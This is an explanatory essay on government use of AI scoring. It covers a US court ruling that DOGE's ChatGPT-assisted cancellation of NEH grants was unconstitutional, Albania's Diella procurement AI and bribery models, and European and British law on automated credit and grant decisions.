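
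### The ruling of 7 May 2026

McMahon first held that DOGE had no authority to cancel the grants. Congress gave the power to award them to NEH's chairperson, advised by a council, and set limited consequences for grantees who fail to meet their obligations. The government replied that DOGE had only advised and that McDonald had made the decision. McDonald testified to this too, and officials are free to follow advice. But his own email said the decision was DOGE's, and he could not explain why some grants were on the list to keep.

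She also found a violation of the First Amendment, which protects free speech. The government argued that it does not have to subsidise every kind of speech and that a new administration may set new priorities. McMahon accepted that it may set new priorities for future grants, within the law. But DOGE had cancelled existing grants because it associated them with a viewpoint it disliked, although Congress had told NEH to support work on the culture of minority and tribal communities. Cancelling grants because the Biden administration had awarded them also violated the amendment, because it penalised a perceived political association.

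The third ground was equal protection, the constitutional limit on treating people differently because of characteristics such as race, religion or sex. The government denied classifying grants by these characteristics and said its aims were merit, lower spending and an end to preferential treatment. The search terms and ChatGPT's explanations contradicted this. ChatGPT had answered yes for discussions honouring Chinese American veterans and no for a programme on war literature for veterans in West Texas. McMahon found no evidence that DOGE had compared the merit of any projects.

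The government's strongest argument was that the case belonged in another court. The Tucker Act sends contract claims against the United States to the Court of Federal Claims, and in 2025 the Supreme Court had largely sided with the government in two emergency orders on cancelled grants. McMahon distinguished those disputes because they arose under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts set aside arbitrary decisions by agencies. The claims she decided rested on the Constitution and on DOGE's lack of authority, and they sought to undo the cancellations rather than collect money. The distinction is reasonable, but a higher court could reject it.

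According to WTOP News' *Judge rules Trump administration's cancellation of humanities grants was unconstitutional* (2026), McMahon permanently barred the administration from terminating the grants, and it was unclear that day whether the government would appeal. No higher court seems to have published a ruling in this case since. The grantees may also have to wait for their money, because the government must withdraw its letters but does not have to pay immediately, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Judge rules DOGE's cuts to humanities grants were unconstitutional*. The wider dispute is still open too. *Appeals court blocks Trump's mass freeze on Biden-era grants* (Guillén, 2026) describes an August decision in a different case, where the court ruled against a freeze on grants but said that agencies can't be forced to pay them out.

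### Which faults human scoring would have cured

The most serious fault was the unlawful criterion. A more accurate model would only have applied it more thoroughly, and human scoring would not have fixed it either. NEH's staff had already rated the grants for DEI without ChatGPT, and McMahon treated their ratings as part of the same unconstitutional process.

A separate fault was that the criterion was vague, so ChatGPT had to supply its meaning. The table shows whether four grants meet each of three possible definitions of DEI. ChatGPT answered yes for all four grants.

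| Grant | Pays for a diversity programme | Is about a minority group | Aims to reach more people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthology of Holocaust fiction | No | Yes | No |
| Whaling museum pavilion | No | No | Yes |
| Digitising Boston Pops concert recordings | No | No | Yes |
| History of plastics in American cities | No | No | No |

Human scoring would have only partly fixed this. Fox had a definition in mind, since he testified that he looked for a focus on "any ethnicity, culture, gender". If he had applied it himself, he would probably have spared the last three grants but still cancelled the anthology. Other people would have used other definitions. But people can ask what a word means, and when two of them disagree, as Fox and McDonald did about the Colfax documentary, their disagreement reveals that the criterion is unclear. It would be better to write the definition down and have two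 people and the model try it on twenty grants before anyone relies on it.

McMahon suspects that ChatGPT inferred that DOGE wanted reasons to cancel grants and supplied them. This is possible, given how sensitive language models are to wording, but nobody tested it. A literal reading of "at all" would have produced many of the same answers.

The remaining fault is that nobody checked ChatGPT's answers. Its explanation for the grant on the history of plastics was that the plastics industry had influenced city officials, which has nothing to do with DEI on any of the three definitions. A person scoring that grant would have had to read the description and would probably have got it right, and a person reviewing ChatGPT's answer could have caught the mistake just as easily. Spending two minutes checking each of the roughly 1,160 answers against its grant description would have taken about 39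 hours, and Fox and Cavanaugh had three weeks. Reading the applications for half an hour each would have taken about 580 hours, but neither human scoring nor a review of the answers would have made up for skipping them.

If DOGE had corrected only the vagueness and the lack of checking, it would have produced a tidier list of unlawful cancellations.

### The defence that ChatGPT decided

The government argued that any classification by viewpoint came from ChatGPT. It said Fox had used the tool only to draw out relevant context and help with the explanations, and Fox called its answers an "intermediary step". That would have been a fair description if he had then judged the answers himself, but the government could not name any grant that he had spared because he disagreed with ChatGPT.

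McMahon called ChatGPT "the Government's chosen instrument" because DOGE had picked the tool, written the question and adopted the answers. She compared the defence to that of a lawyer who blames AI for invented cases in a brief, an excuse that does not spare the lawyer punishment.

Her reasoning supports the more general principle that whoever chooses the question and acts on the answer is responsible for the result. The question determines what counts against a grant. If Fox had asked which grantees were late with their reports, the anthology's subject would have been irrelevant. ChatGPT's "yes" was only text in a spreadsheet until DOGE acted on it by cancelling the grant.

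Fox left DEI undefined and used whatever meaning ChatGPT supplied, so he is responsible for that meaning too, even if ChatGPT made a choice of sorts in supplying it. Otherwise officials could escape responsibility by asking vaguer questions. OpenAI did not cancel any grants, though it may deserve criticism for a poor answer.

The principle also distinguishes the person who makes a decision from the person whose name is on it. McDonald neither wrote the question nor decided what to do with the answers, but he is responsible for letting DOGE put his name on decisions that he had told it were not his.

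### When a lawful criterion goes wrong

Fox told the plaintiffs' lawyers that he agreed with several of ChatGPT's answers, which makes responsibility in this case fairly easy to assign. It would be harder to assign in a hypothetical case where an official may lawfully cancel a grant if its final report is more than 90 days late. She defines "late" precisely and gives a model the complete files. The model flags 100 grants, but for 20 of them it missed a letter extending the deadline. She doesn't notice the errors and cancels all 100 grants.

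She chose a good question, but in those 20 cases the model's output in effect showed only whether the report had missed its original deadline. It would be unfair to say that she meant to cancel grants with valid extensions, but she did cancel them, and her agency had no lawful reason to. However careful she was, the agency should restore all 20 grants, because the grantees had no control over the model and only the agency can reverse the decision.

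How much she is to blame depends on what she did to find mistakes. If she had read 20 of the 100 flagged files at random, she would have had a better than 99% chance of finding at least one error. If there had been only one error, the chance would have been 20%, and she could have missed it without being careless. She could also have written to the grantees before cancelling any grants, since a grantee with an extension letter would usually send it. DOGE instead told grantees in its letters that exceptional circumstances had made the usual notification impossible.

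The law may protect these 20 grantees less than it protected the humanities scholars. McMahon writes that AI classifications become the government's own once it adopts them in official actions. But suppose most of the 20 grants were for work on Black history, and nothing in the model's output mentioned race. She notes that a neutral policy with unequal effects violates equal protection only if it has a discriminatory purpose, and the official had no such purpose and no objection to anyone's viewpoint. The grantees would probably have to argue that the cancellations were arbitrary. McMahon left that kind of claim undecided, and the Supreme Court's orders may keep it out of her court.

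They would also need to find out what had happened. The government's first record contained 27 documents and, as at White Sands, left out the AI. The grantees learned about ChatGPT only after McMahon ordered the government to produce more documents. ChatGPT's explanations then helped them because many openly mentioned race, religion or sex. A list of wrong dates would look like ordinary paperwork. The grantees would be best placed to spot the mistakes, if the agency showed them the dates before it cancelled their grants.

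## Albania's plan to have an AI judge public tenders

Probably the best argument for automated scoring is that a machine has no relatives to favour and no use for a bribe. Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, made this argument government policy in September 2025, when he announced that an AI system called Diella would handle public tenders, in which firms bid for government contracts. According to El País' *Albania, el laboratorio de Europa en el que la IA combate*, Rama calls Albania "a country of cousins", where fair dealing is hard because everyone knows someone. Speaking from a screen in parliament, Diella's avatar said that it had no relatives to favour and no friends to give contracts to. Research on bribery supports the argument, but only if nobody can influence the machine.

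### What a bribed evaluator sells

Burguet and Che (2004), in *Competitive procurement with corruption*, model a public buyer who wants high quality at a low price but needs an official to judge the quality. Each bid's score is

S = (s × q) − p

where q is quality, p is price and s is the weight on quality. If q is measured in euros of value to the public, a weight of 1 counts quality at exactly what it is worth.

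A corrupt official can overstate a firm's quality by up to m, because a bigger lie would be too obvious. For example, an official can't claim that a conventional train is better than the newest high-speed model, but can rank one high-speed train above another. The firms offer bribes when they submit their bids, and only the winner pays its bribe. The official helps the firm that offers the higher bribe whenever that help is enough for it to win.

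The favour adds s × m to a bid's score, the same as a price cut of that size. Giving quality more weight therefore increases the value of the favour the official can sell.

Suppose firm A can do work worth €50 million to the public at a cost of €20 million, and firm B can do work worth €48 million at a cost of €22 million. If the official is honest and the weight is 1, A can charge €24 million and still win, because B would have to bid below its cost to beat A's score of 26. If the official can add 5 points to B's score, A would have to bid €19 million to be sure of winning without a bribe, which is below its cost. So A offers bribes too, and both firms add the bribe to their price. Neither has a single best offer, because the other could beat it with a slightly larger bribe or a much lower price. Burguet and Che's formulas give the average results.

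| | Honest official, weight 1 | Corrupt official, weight 1 | Corrupt official, weight 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average bribe | None | €5m | €2.5m |
| Average price | €24m | €31m | €26m |
| Chance that A wins | 100% | 63% | 70% |
| Average gain to the public (value minus price) | €26m | €18m | €23m |

At the full weight, corruption raises the price by about 30%. Burguet and Che cite an estimate that corruption adds 10% to 45% to the value of contracts in Europe. The public loses about €8 million. This is more than the official receives because bribery also weakens competition on price. A, the better firm, expects a profit of about €4 million with or without the corruption, so even it has little reason to complain.

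Burguet and Che's remedy is to give quality less weight than it is worth, as in the last column. The figures there are based on firms offering the same quality as before. They would actually offer less, because each extra euro of quality would add only 50 cents' worth to their score.

Burguet and Che also advise a buyer with a corrupt official to leave A some of its advantage, and sometimes to deduct points from B. If the official were honest, the buyer could push A's price down by deducting points from A's score, which would make B a closer rival. With a corrupt official, though, a close contest makes the favour more likely to decide the winner.

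Automated scoring that nobody could influence would reduce m to zero, and the buyer could then safely give quality its full weight. The results in the example would return to those in the first column.

### Diella from September 2025 to November 2026

Diella began in January 2025 as a chatbot that helped citizens use e-Albania, the government's online portal. AKSHI, the state agency for digital services, developed and runs it with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI, according to Vanguardia's *Diella, la primera ‘ministra’ en Albania de IA contra la corrupción*. On 11 September 2025 Rama announced that Diella would become a minister. Akin Gump's *Albania Appoints First AI-Created Government Minister* (2025) describes its new job as assessing each submission "independently and objectively" and quotes Rama's promise of tenders "100% free of corruption". Fortune (2025) reports that a week later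 parliament approved the cabinet's programme with 82 votes out of 140, while the opposition boycotted the vote.

The legal arrangement was more modest. A decree of 19 September made Rama responsible for setting up and running the virtual ministry, and AlgorithmWatch concludes in *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade* that Diella is not really part of the government. Rama also said he was delegating only fast data processing to Diella, not final decisions.

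That statement is sensible, but it conflicts with the promise that tenders will be entirely free of corruption. If an official makes the final decision, a bidder can bribe that official to overrule the machine. Removing the power to overrule it would prevent this, but then nobody could correct the machine's mistakes.

In December 2025 a court placed AKSHI's director and deputy director under house arrest. Prosecutors accuse them of rigging tenders for a criminal group in return for bribes, some of it cash hidden in wine boxes, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026). By mid-August 2026 prosecutors had charged both but not yet indicted anyone. The case raises doubts about leaving the agency in sole control of a system that scores bids. It is not evidence about the quality of the software, because the development of Diella was not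 among the suspect tenders and no evidence has been reported that anyone used Diella itself for fraud.

In September 2026 the Balkan Investigative Reporting Network (BIRN) found that Diella's role in tenders was still unclear, Vanguardia reports. Reida Kashta, head of the Public Procurement Agency, told BIRN that the project was "still in development" and that officials had only just finished writing the technical specifications. Rama had said in March that he wanted the AI reform of procurement finished by 2027 because Albania did not yet meet European Union standards (NOA, 2026). The economy minister has since set autumn 2027 as the target for bringing AI into tenders, according to the Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike, ministrja Ibrahimaj*.

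In mid-November 2026 Rama presented a new model in which a central body will buy on behalf of state institutions. He also announced a second AI system, Gjoni, to join Diella. The news site Albeu quotes him as saying the process would be "manually auditable", so that losing bidders could check every page. 24 Orë's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* gives the government's usage figures, but they cover only Diella's original job of helping citizens.

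| Task | Status in mid-November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Helping citizens obtain documents on e-Albania | Running, with about 20,000 interactions a day |
| Assessing every bid | Promised in September 2025, with no report that it has begun |
| Analysing risks and preparing tender documents | Announced, with work on the new system just beginning |
| Keeping a virtual file on each business, to spare firms from gathering documents for every bid | Announced |
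| Gjoni's work on "a range of procurement processes" | Announced without details |

The plan also seems to have narrowed. Albeu's account of the November presentation mentions risk analysis and paperwork but not scoring. Andi Hoxhaj, a legal scholar at King's College London, told El País that Diella is meant to detect irregularities and check whether firms are eligible to bid. He thought it was too early to judge the system.

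A corrupt insider has less to sell when a system only flags possible problems than when it scores bids, because a warning doesn't decide who wins the contract. The insider could still take bribes to suppress a warning.

It is also unclear who would answer for a wrong decision. Opposition politicians asked whom the police would arrest if Diella made a mistake or helped a fraud, and the Democratic Party took the question of responsibility to the Constitutional Court. The court does not seem to have ruled on it. The decree makes Rama responsible for the system in general, but according to Vanguardia the government never named anyone legally responsible for Diella's decisions. A prime minister can't check every tender, so it would be more practical to make the body that awards a contract answer to the losing bidders, and a named official answer for the system's settings.

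### Where the opportunity to cheat moves

Bidders can try to manipulate an AI system through the documents they submit, but the people who run it have easier ways to choose the winner.

A tender can be rigged through its criteria. Burguet and Che mention contracts steered by a few added lines that demanded equipment only one company made. In Albania, an official has told prosecutors that the criteria for AKSHI tenders were fixed in advance and that the documents came from an email address that hid the sender, according to Vox News' *Emirton Suli's testimony in SPAK* (2026). This is only an allegation. But if someone did write the criteria to suit a chosen firm, even an AI that applied them perfectly would give that firm the contract.

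When only one firm bids for a tender, the criteria may have been tailored to it. Rama says this happened in 12% of Albania's public works tenders in 2025, compared with an average of 14% in the European Union, according to Scan TV. The comparison is only mildly reassuring, because sham bidders would make a fixed tender look competitive, and prosecutors in the AKSHI case accuse businessmen of sham participation in tenders, according to the Tirana Times.

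Whoever chooses the model and writes its instructions can influence the result less visibly. An instruction to value "experience with similar public bodies" helps the firm that already holds the contract, though it sounds neutral. Someone who knows roughly what each firm will offer can test twenty such phrases and keep the one that helps a friend most. An auditor who saw only the final version would see nothing improper.

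The data are another target. If Diella keeps a file on every business, anyone who can edit the files can remove a firm's tax debt or add a missed deadline, and Diella would then apply its scoring rules correctly to false information. One edit could affect every tender the firm enters until someone notices it, whereas a bribed evaluator usually affects one tender.

An official who can run the scoring repeatedly doesn't need to change anything at all. In the flood example, random errors put the wall ahead of the better wetlands about three times in ten. If an official runs the scoring nine times and may keep whichever result he likes, the chance of getting at least one win for the wall is

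1 − 0.7⁹ ≈ 0.96

or 96%. If the rules make him average all nine runs, the wall's chance falls to about 6%. Both figures assume unrelated errors. Runs of the same model would share some, which would make both rerunning and averaging less effective.

Some corruption does not involve scoring. In the AKSHI case, prosecutors say the suspects used threats and violence to make rival firms withdraw their appeals. *Corruption and competition in procurement* (Celentani and Ganuza, 2002) studies an official who also checks the finished work and can take a bribe to accept poor quality. *Corruption and Competition in Procurement Auctions* (Compte, Lambert-Mogiliansky and Verdier, 2005) models an official who sells firms a chance to change their bids, which also helps the firms collude to keep prices high. A firm that can no longer buy points from an evaluator may use these methods instead.

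Automated scoring also concentrates power. A firm that wants ten contracts may now have to bribe ten evaluation boards, but with a single system it may need to bribe only one person who can change the system's instructions or the firm's file. Jorida Tabaku, an opposition member of parliament, told El País that AI could become a black box that centralises power instead of exposing abuse. But the state would also have fewer people to watch, and a change to a computer file can leave a record, unlike a private conversation between an evaluator and a bidder.

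### Safeguards against the people who run the system

The Albanian government says Diella's decisions will be auditable, but by August 2026 it had not fully explained how Diella would oversee tenders, according to IntelliNews.

The first is to fix the settings before anyone opens the bids. These include the model version, its instructions, the criteria, the weights and the number of runs. Publishing them would let outsiders see whether anyone changed them later, but would also let bidders test their drafts on the same set-up. One compromise is to publish the criteria and weights in full, but only a digital fingerprint of the instructions. This is a short code calculated from the text, and changing even one word would change the code. After the award, the agency would release the instructions so that anyone could check that they match the fingerprint.

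This prevents late changes but not a bad choice made at the start. Firms need time to object to the criteria before they bid. An insider could also leak the secret instructions to one bidder, which would be worse than giving them to every bidder.

The second safeguard is a log of every run, including those the agency discards, kept by a body that the agency doesn't control. This makes it much harder to rerun the scoring until a favoured firm wins. But someone with copies of the bids could still try out the scoring on another computer, and the log would not reveal false data. To catch false data, each firm should be able to see its own file and a list of the changes to it. Firms will report errors that hurt them but not errors that help them, so an outsider also has to compare a sample of the files with the original licences and tax records.

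A third safeguard is to have an independent body rerun the scoring from the original documents. This would reveal whether an agency had altered the results, but not whether the criteria were unfair or the data false, because the rerun would use the same criteria and data. Since language models can give different answers to the same question, the rules must also set in advance how much difference is acceptable. If the winner changes from one rerun to the next, the scores are too close to decide the contract, and the rules should provide another way to choose, such as the lower price.

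Reruns also require the same model to be available months later, when a dispute reaches court. A company that supplies a model over the internet may have replaced it by then. The state could avoid this problem by using a model it can store and run itself. The European Union Institute for Security Studies (EUISS) has raised the related concern that Albania may come to depend on foreign technology.

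The manual checks Rama promised would also help, because a losing firm can, without understanding the software, see whether a page of the winning bid supports the bid's score. Reading the pages would not reveal how many times someone ran the system or how they chose its instructions. The checks also require someone willing to make them. The firms in the AKSHI case allegedly faced violence when they appealed, and in Burguet and Che's model even the better firm may earn as much under corruption as without it. Auditors should therefore pick tenders at random instead of waiting for complaints, and they should not report to the agency that runs the system.

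## The SCHUFA judgment and European rules on scores that decide

Albania has not yet settled who is responsible for Diella's decisions, but courts in the European Union (EU) have had to settle a similar question about credit scores. When a credit agency scores a customer and a bank turns her down, the agency can say the bank decided, and the bank can say it only followed the score.

### A refused loan

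The leading case began in July 2018, when a woman applied to the German bank TeamBank for a €5,000 loan. PPC Land's *German court says Schufa must explain why credit scores hurt consumers* reports that SCHUFA, Germany's dominant credit agency, sent the bank a score of 85.96% for her. TeamBank classed this as "significantly increased to high risk" and refused the loan, although SCHUFA had no negative payment entries for her.

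When she asked SCHUFA to explain, it told her the score and outlined its methods, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers made the actual decisions. Those customers generally don't know how SCHUFA calculates a score, so the bank could not have explained it either.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to certain automated decisions. The right applies when there is a decision, it is based solely on automated processing, and it affects the person legally or in a similarly significant way. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) applied these conditions to credit scores in *OQ v Land Hessen* in December 2023.

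The GDPR does not define "decision", but the judges found the concept broad enough to include calculating a score. SCHUFA had clearly calculated the score by machine. To assess the score's effect, the judges relied on the German court's finding that a bank almost always refuses the loan when the score is too low. They concluded that producing a score is itself an automated decision when the recipient "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to make, carry out or end a contract with the person.

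The judges also reasoned that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would owe no explanation and the bank would have to explain a calculation it had never seen. This is a good reason to put the duty to explain on the agency, though lawmakers could also have solved the problem by requiring banks to obtain the explanation.

An automated decision of this kind is unlawful unless it is necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. But Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the score counted as a decision because of a factual finding about banks. The same SCHUFA score could therefore be a decision at one bank and only information at another, depending on whether the bank follows it.

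### The explanation a person can demand

In the second case, an Austrian phone company refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had automatically rated her as not creditworthy. The information the agency later gave her suggested her credit was very good. The CJEU held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025) that a person in her position has a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data.

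The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, so an agency can't meet the duty by handing over a complex formula or describing every step. The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell the person scored how far different data would have changed the result. An agency that claims a trade secret must show the information to a data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much that person may see.

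A weighted sum makes part of this easy. Suppose a researcher's total score is 62, the funding line is 65 and feasibility has a weight of 0.3. Anyone who knows the weights can work out that she would have needed 10 more points on feasibility.

Identifying what would have earned those 10 points from a language model is much harder. The reason the model writes beside a score may not be what produced it. A funder can test the reason by changing the application and scoring it again. If the stated reason is a vague timetable, but making the timetable precise doesn't change the score, the reason is probably wrong.

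Answering rejected applicants with standard phrases is not enough either. Hamburg's data protection authority fined a financial company €492,000 in September 2025 for doing this to credit card applicants, according to datenschutz notizen's *Automated Credit Scoring Under Scrutiny in Europe*.

### Later rulings on when a score decides

The CJEU left national courts to determine whether a score was decisive in a particular case. PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions* describes how German courts disagreed about what proof was needed. A court in Bayreuth presumed that the score was decisive, partly because businesses pay for it, and awarded the claimant €3,000. Appeal courts in Munich and Nuremberg required concrete proof that the score had determined the particular decision.

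The Wiesbaden court that sent the SCHUFA case to the CJEU gave its own ruling in late 2025. TeamBank had argued that the score was one factor among many, including income and debts. The court applied Article 22 anyway, PPC Land reports. It inferred that the score carried substantial weight because TeamBank used a scoring model built for its riskier loans and consulted it for every application. The court ordered SCHUFA to explain the woman's own score and rank the factors by their influence on it.

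On 21 October 2026 the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, ruled on four other cases. Claimants must in principle prove that the score was decisive, according to dpa-AFX's *Auskunft über Schufa-Score* (2026). But if SCHUFA sent a company their score and the company turned them down around the same time, courts will presume that the score was decisive. People who have never been turned down cannot rely on the ruling, according to Berliner Zeitung's *Schufa-Urteil*. From 20 November 2026, a new German law requires SCHUFA to explain its methods whether or not the person was turned down, according to Reuters' *Schufa erzielt am BGH Teilerfolg über Auskunftspflicht* (2026).

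The timing of a refusal is weak evidence on its own. If a bank requests a score for every application, every refusal will come soon after a score, even if the bank ignores the scores. The presumption makes more sense as a rule about who has to produce evidence, because an applicant can't see how the bank decides. SCHUFA may not be able to either, so it might need the bank's help to rebut the presumption.

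Austria's data protection authority had an easier case in September 2025. An energy supplier confirmed a customer's online application, then rejected it within about a minute without human involvement, using a score from the credit agency KSV1870. The customer complained, and the authority barred KSV1870 from scoring them for such automated decisions without consent. According to datenschutz notizen, the authority accepted the supplier's own automated check as necessary for entering into a contract but reprimanded the supplier for explaining too little. KSV1870 could not use the contract exception because it had no contract with the customer.

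### Three panels that receive AI scores

Suppose a funder offers 60 fellowships, 300 people apply, and a panel sees an AI system's total score for each applicant before it decides. If the panel followed the scores, it would reject the 240 lowest-scoring applicants. The table applies the CJEU's test to panels that change 0%, 5% or 40% of the scores.

| Scores changed | Effect on the 240 people the AI ranked too low | Is the AI score decisive? |
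|---|---|---|
| 0 of 300 | The panel rejects all of them | Almost certainly |
| 15 of 300 (5%) | The panel rejects at least 225, or 94% | Probably |
| 120 of 300 (40%) | Depends on whose scores the panel changes | Probably not, but possibly for some applicants |

Even expert reviewers often disagree about the same application, so it would be hard to believe the first panel if it said it had read every application and agreed with the AI each time. The second panel did change some scores, but a low AI score still almost always led to rejection.

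The third panel may be less independent than it looks, because its 120 changes could all concern the 150 applicants with the highest AI scores. If it rejected the other 150 without reading their applications, the AI decided the outcome for those 150 people. A funder should therefore check low scorers' outcomes separately, since an overall rate of changes can hide an automatic cut-off.

The phrase "almost all cases" also fits a competition less well than a loan. The funder has only 60 fellowships. Even a panel that had never seen the AI scores and whose opinions were unrelated to them would therefore reject about 80% of the people the AI ranked too low. If only 5% of applicants could win, the panel would reject about 95% of those people.

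A funder could measure the AI's influence by hiding its scores from the panel for a random sample of applicants. If low scorers win 12% of the time when the panel can't see their scores and 2% when it can, seeing the scores cuts their chances by five sixths. No court has said how large such an effect must be for a score to count as decisive. Soon after the SCHUFA judgment, Hoffmann (2023) noted in *Datenschutzrechtliche Grenzen für das „Scoring“* that the ruling leaves open when a score stops being decisive and how anyone could prove it.

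The judgment establishes that having a person sign the final decision is not a complete defence. It also puts less weight on access to a score than the US court did in the White Sands case, where receiving an AI report was enough to make it part of the record. A European panel can receive a score without the score counting as a decision, as long as the panel does not draw strongly on it.

### Companies and the AI Act

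Article 22 protects natural persons (human beings), so a construction company can't use it to challenge the score of its bid. A researcher applying for a fellowship in her own name can use it, and a self-employed translator bidding for a contract probably can too. A university's grant application falls between these cases. The university is the applicant, but the score may depend heavily on one named scientist's record, and she may lose her job if the grant is refused.

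The EU's AI Act places its strictest duties for permitted AI systems on uses it classes as high-risk. Annex III lists many of these uses, including assessing people's creditworthiness, selecting job applicants, deciding admission to education and determining eligibility for essential public benefits. It does not list scoring bids or research grants. An AI system that scores bids to build a hospital is therefore normally not high-risk, even though an AI credit check for a €10 phone contract is.

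The list could still cover some grants. A fellowship with an employment contract may count as recruitment, and a hardship grant may count as an essential benefit. The Act exempts some listed systems that only do preparatory work, but not those that profile people, such as a system that scores applicants on their personal records.

Article 14 requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, override or ignore a result, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither article sets a minimum rate at which reviewers must change results, so the panel that changed nothing could comply. Compliance would not show that the panel had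 any real chance of catching errors, and the experiments on reviewers give reason to test this.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* reports that an amending law, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

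Article 86 of the AI Act also gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on high-risk systems. In November 2024, a court in Sofia asked the CJEU whether this article lets a phone customer find out how a company automatically calculated his bills, according to EUR-Lex's *YETTEL BULGARIA* (2025). Annex III does not cover phone bills, so the customer's argument faces the same obstacle as a losing bidder's would.

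### Italy's rules for public contracts

Italian law does protect companies, under rules that grew out of a dispute over teachers. The education ministry had used an algorithm to assign teachers to schools, and some ended up far from home despite their stated preferences. In judgment 2270 of April 2019, the Council of State, Italy's highest administrative court, accepted that the ministry could automate such work. But it required that the people affected be able to find out how the algorithm worked, including its priorities and data, and that judges be able to review it fully.

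In judgment 8472 of December 2019 the Council of State added that an algorithm must not be the only basis for a decision, and that somebody in the process must be able to check, confirm or refute its result. The judges drew partly on Article 22 of the GDPR, but they treated these principles as general requirements for public administration.

Article 30 of the 2023 public contracts code applies the principles to procurement. Bidders have the right to know that an automated process concerns them and to receive meaningful information about its logic. The human check is compulsory, and the authority must take measures to prevent discrimination between bidders. When an authority buys or develops an automated tool, it must secure access to the source code and documentation. That prevents the situation in the SCHUFA case, where the bank used a score it could not explain.

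The Italian rule depends on what the reviewer can do, while the CJEU's test depends on how strongly the recipient follows the score, so the two can lead to different conclusions about the same panel. A panel that changes no scores could satisfy Article 30 if its members had the documents, time and authority to reject a result. A panel that changes 40% of the scores after a quick glance could fail Article 30, because members who have not read the bids can't confirm or refute any of the scores.

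An authority can easily claim on paper that it meets a rule about ability. Article 30 sets no minimum time per bid and does not require authorities to test whether their reviewers catch errors. A losing bidder would have a stronger case if it could show that the panel never opened the relevant documents or approved 80 bids in an hour.

Italy's 2025 AI law (Law 132) allows public bodies to use AI only to support their decisions, and the person who takes a decision remains solely responsible for it. This gives a losing bidder someone to hold to account, but it could be unfair to an official whose superiors gave her a faulty tool and little time to check it.

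### Britain's test of meaningful human involvement

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but replaced its version of Article 22 through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging whether involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling. Ministers may issue regulations on what counts as meaningful.

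The British rules are more permissive than Article 22. An organisation may generally make significant decisions about people by machine, with tighter limits where it uses sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. It must tell people about such decisions and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

The wording puts the focus on what the reviewer did. Suppose the panel that changed 5% of the scores had read all 300 applications and recorded its own reasons. A British court could well find its involvement meaningful. The same process might still count as automated under the CJEU's test, because the AI's low scores nearly always led to rejection. If the panel had only skimmed a list of totals and changed 15 that looked odd, the process would probably count as automated under both tests.

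The position of an outside company that supplies the scores is less clear in Britain. British courts may take the SCHUFA judgment into account, but it does not bind them because the CJEU gave it after Brexit. A scoring company could argue that no solely automated decision took place because the funder's staff were meaningfully involved.

The British rules, like Article 22, protect only individuals, so a company that loses a public tender has to rely on procurement law. Under that law, the authority generally sends each bidder a summary of how it assessed their bid, but the Procurement Act 2023 does not specifically require the summary to disclose whether AI produced the scores.
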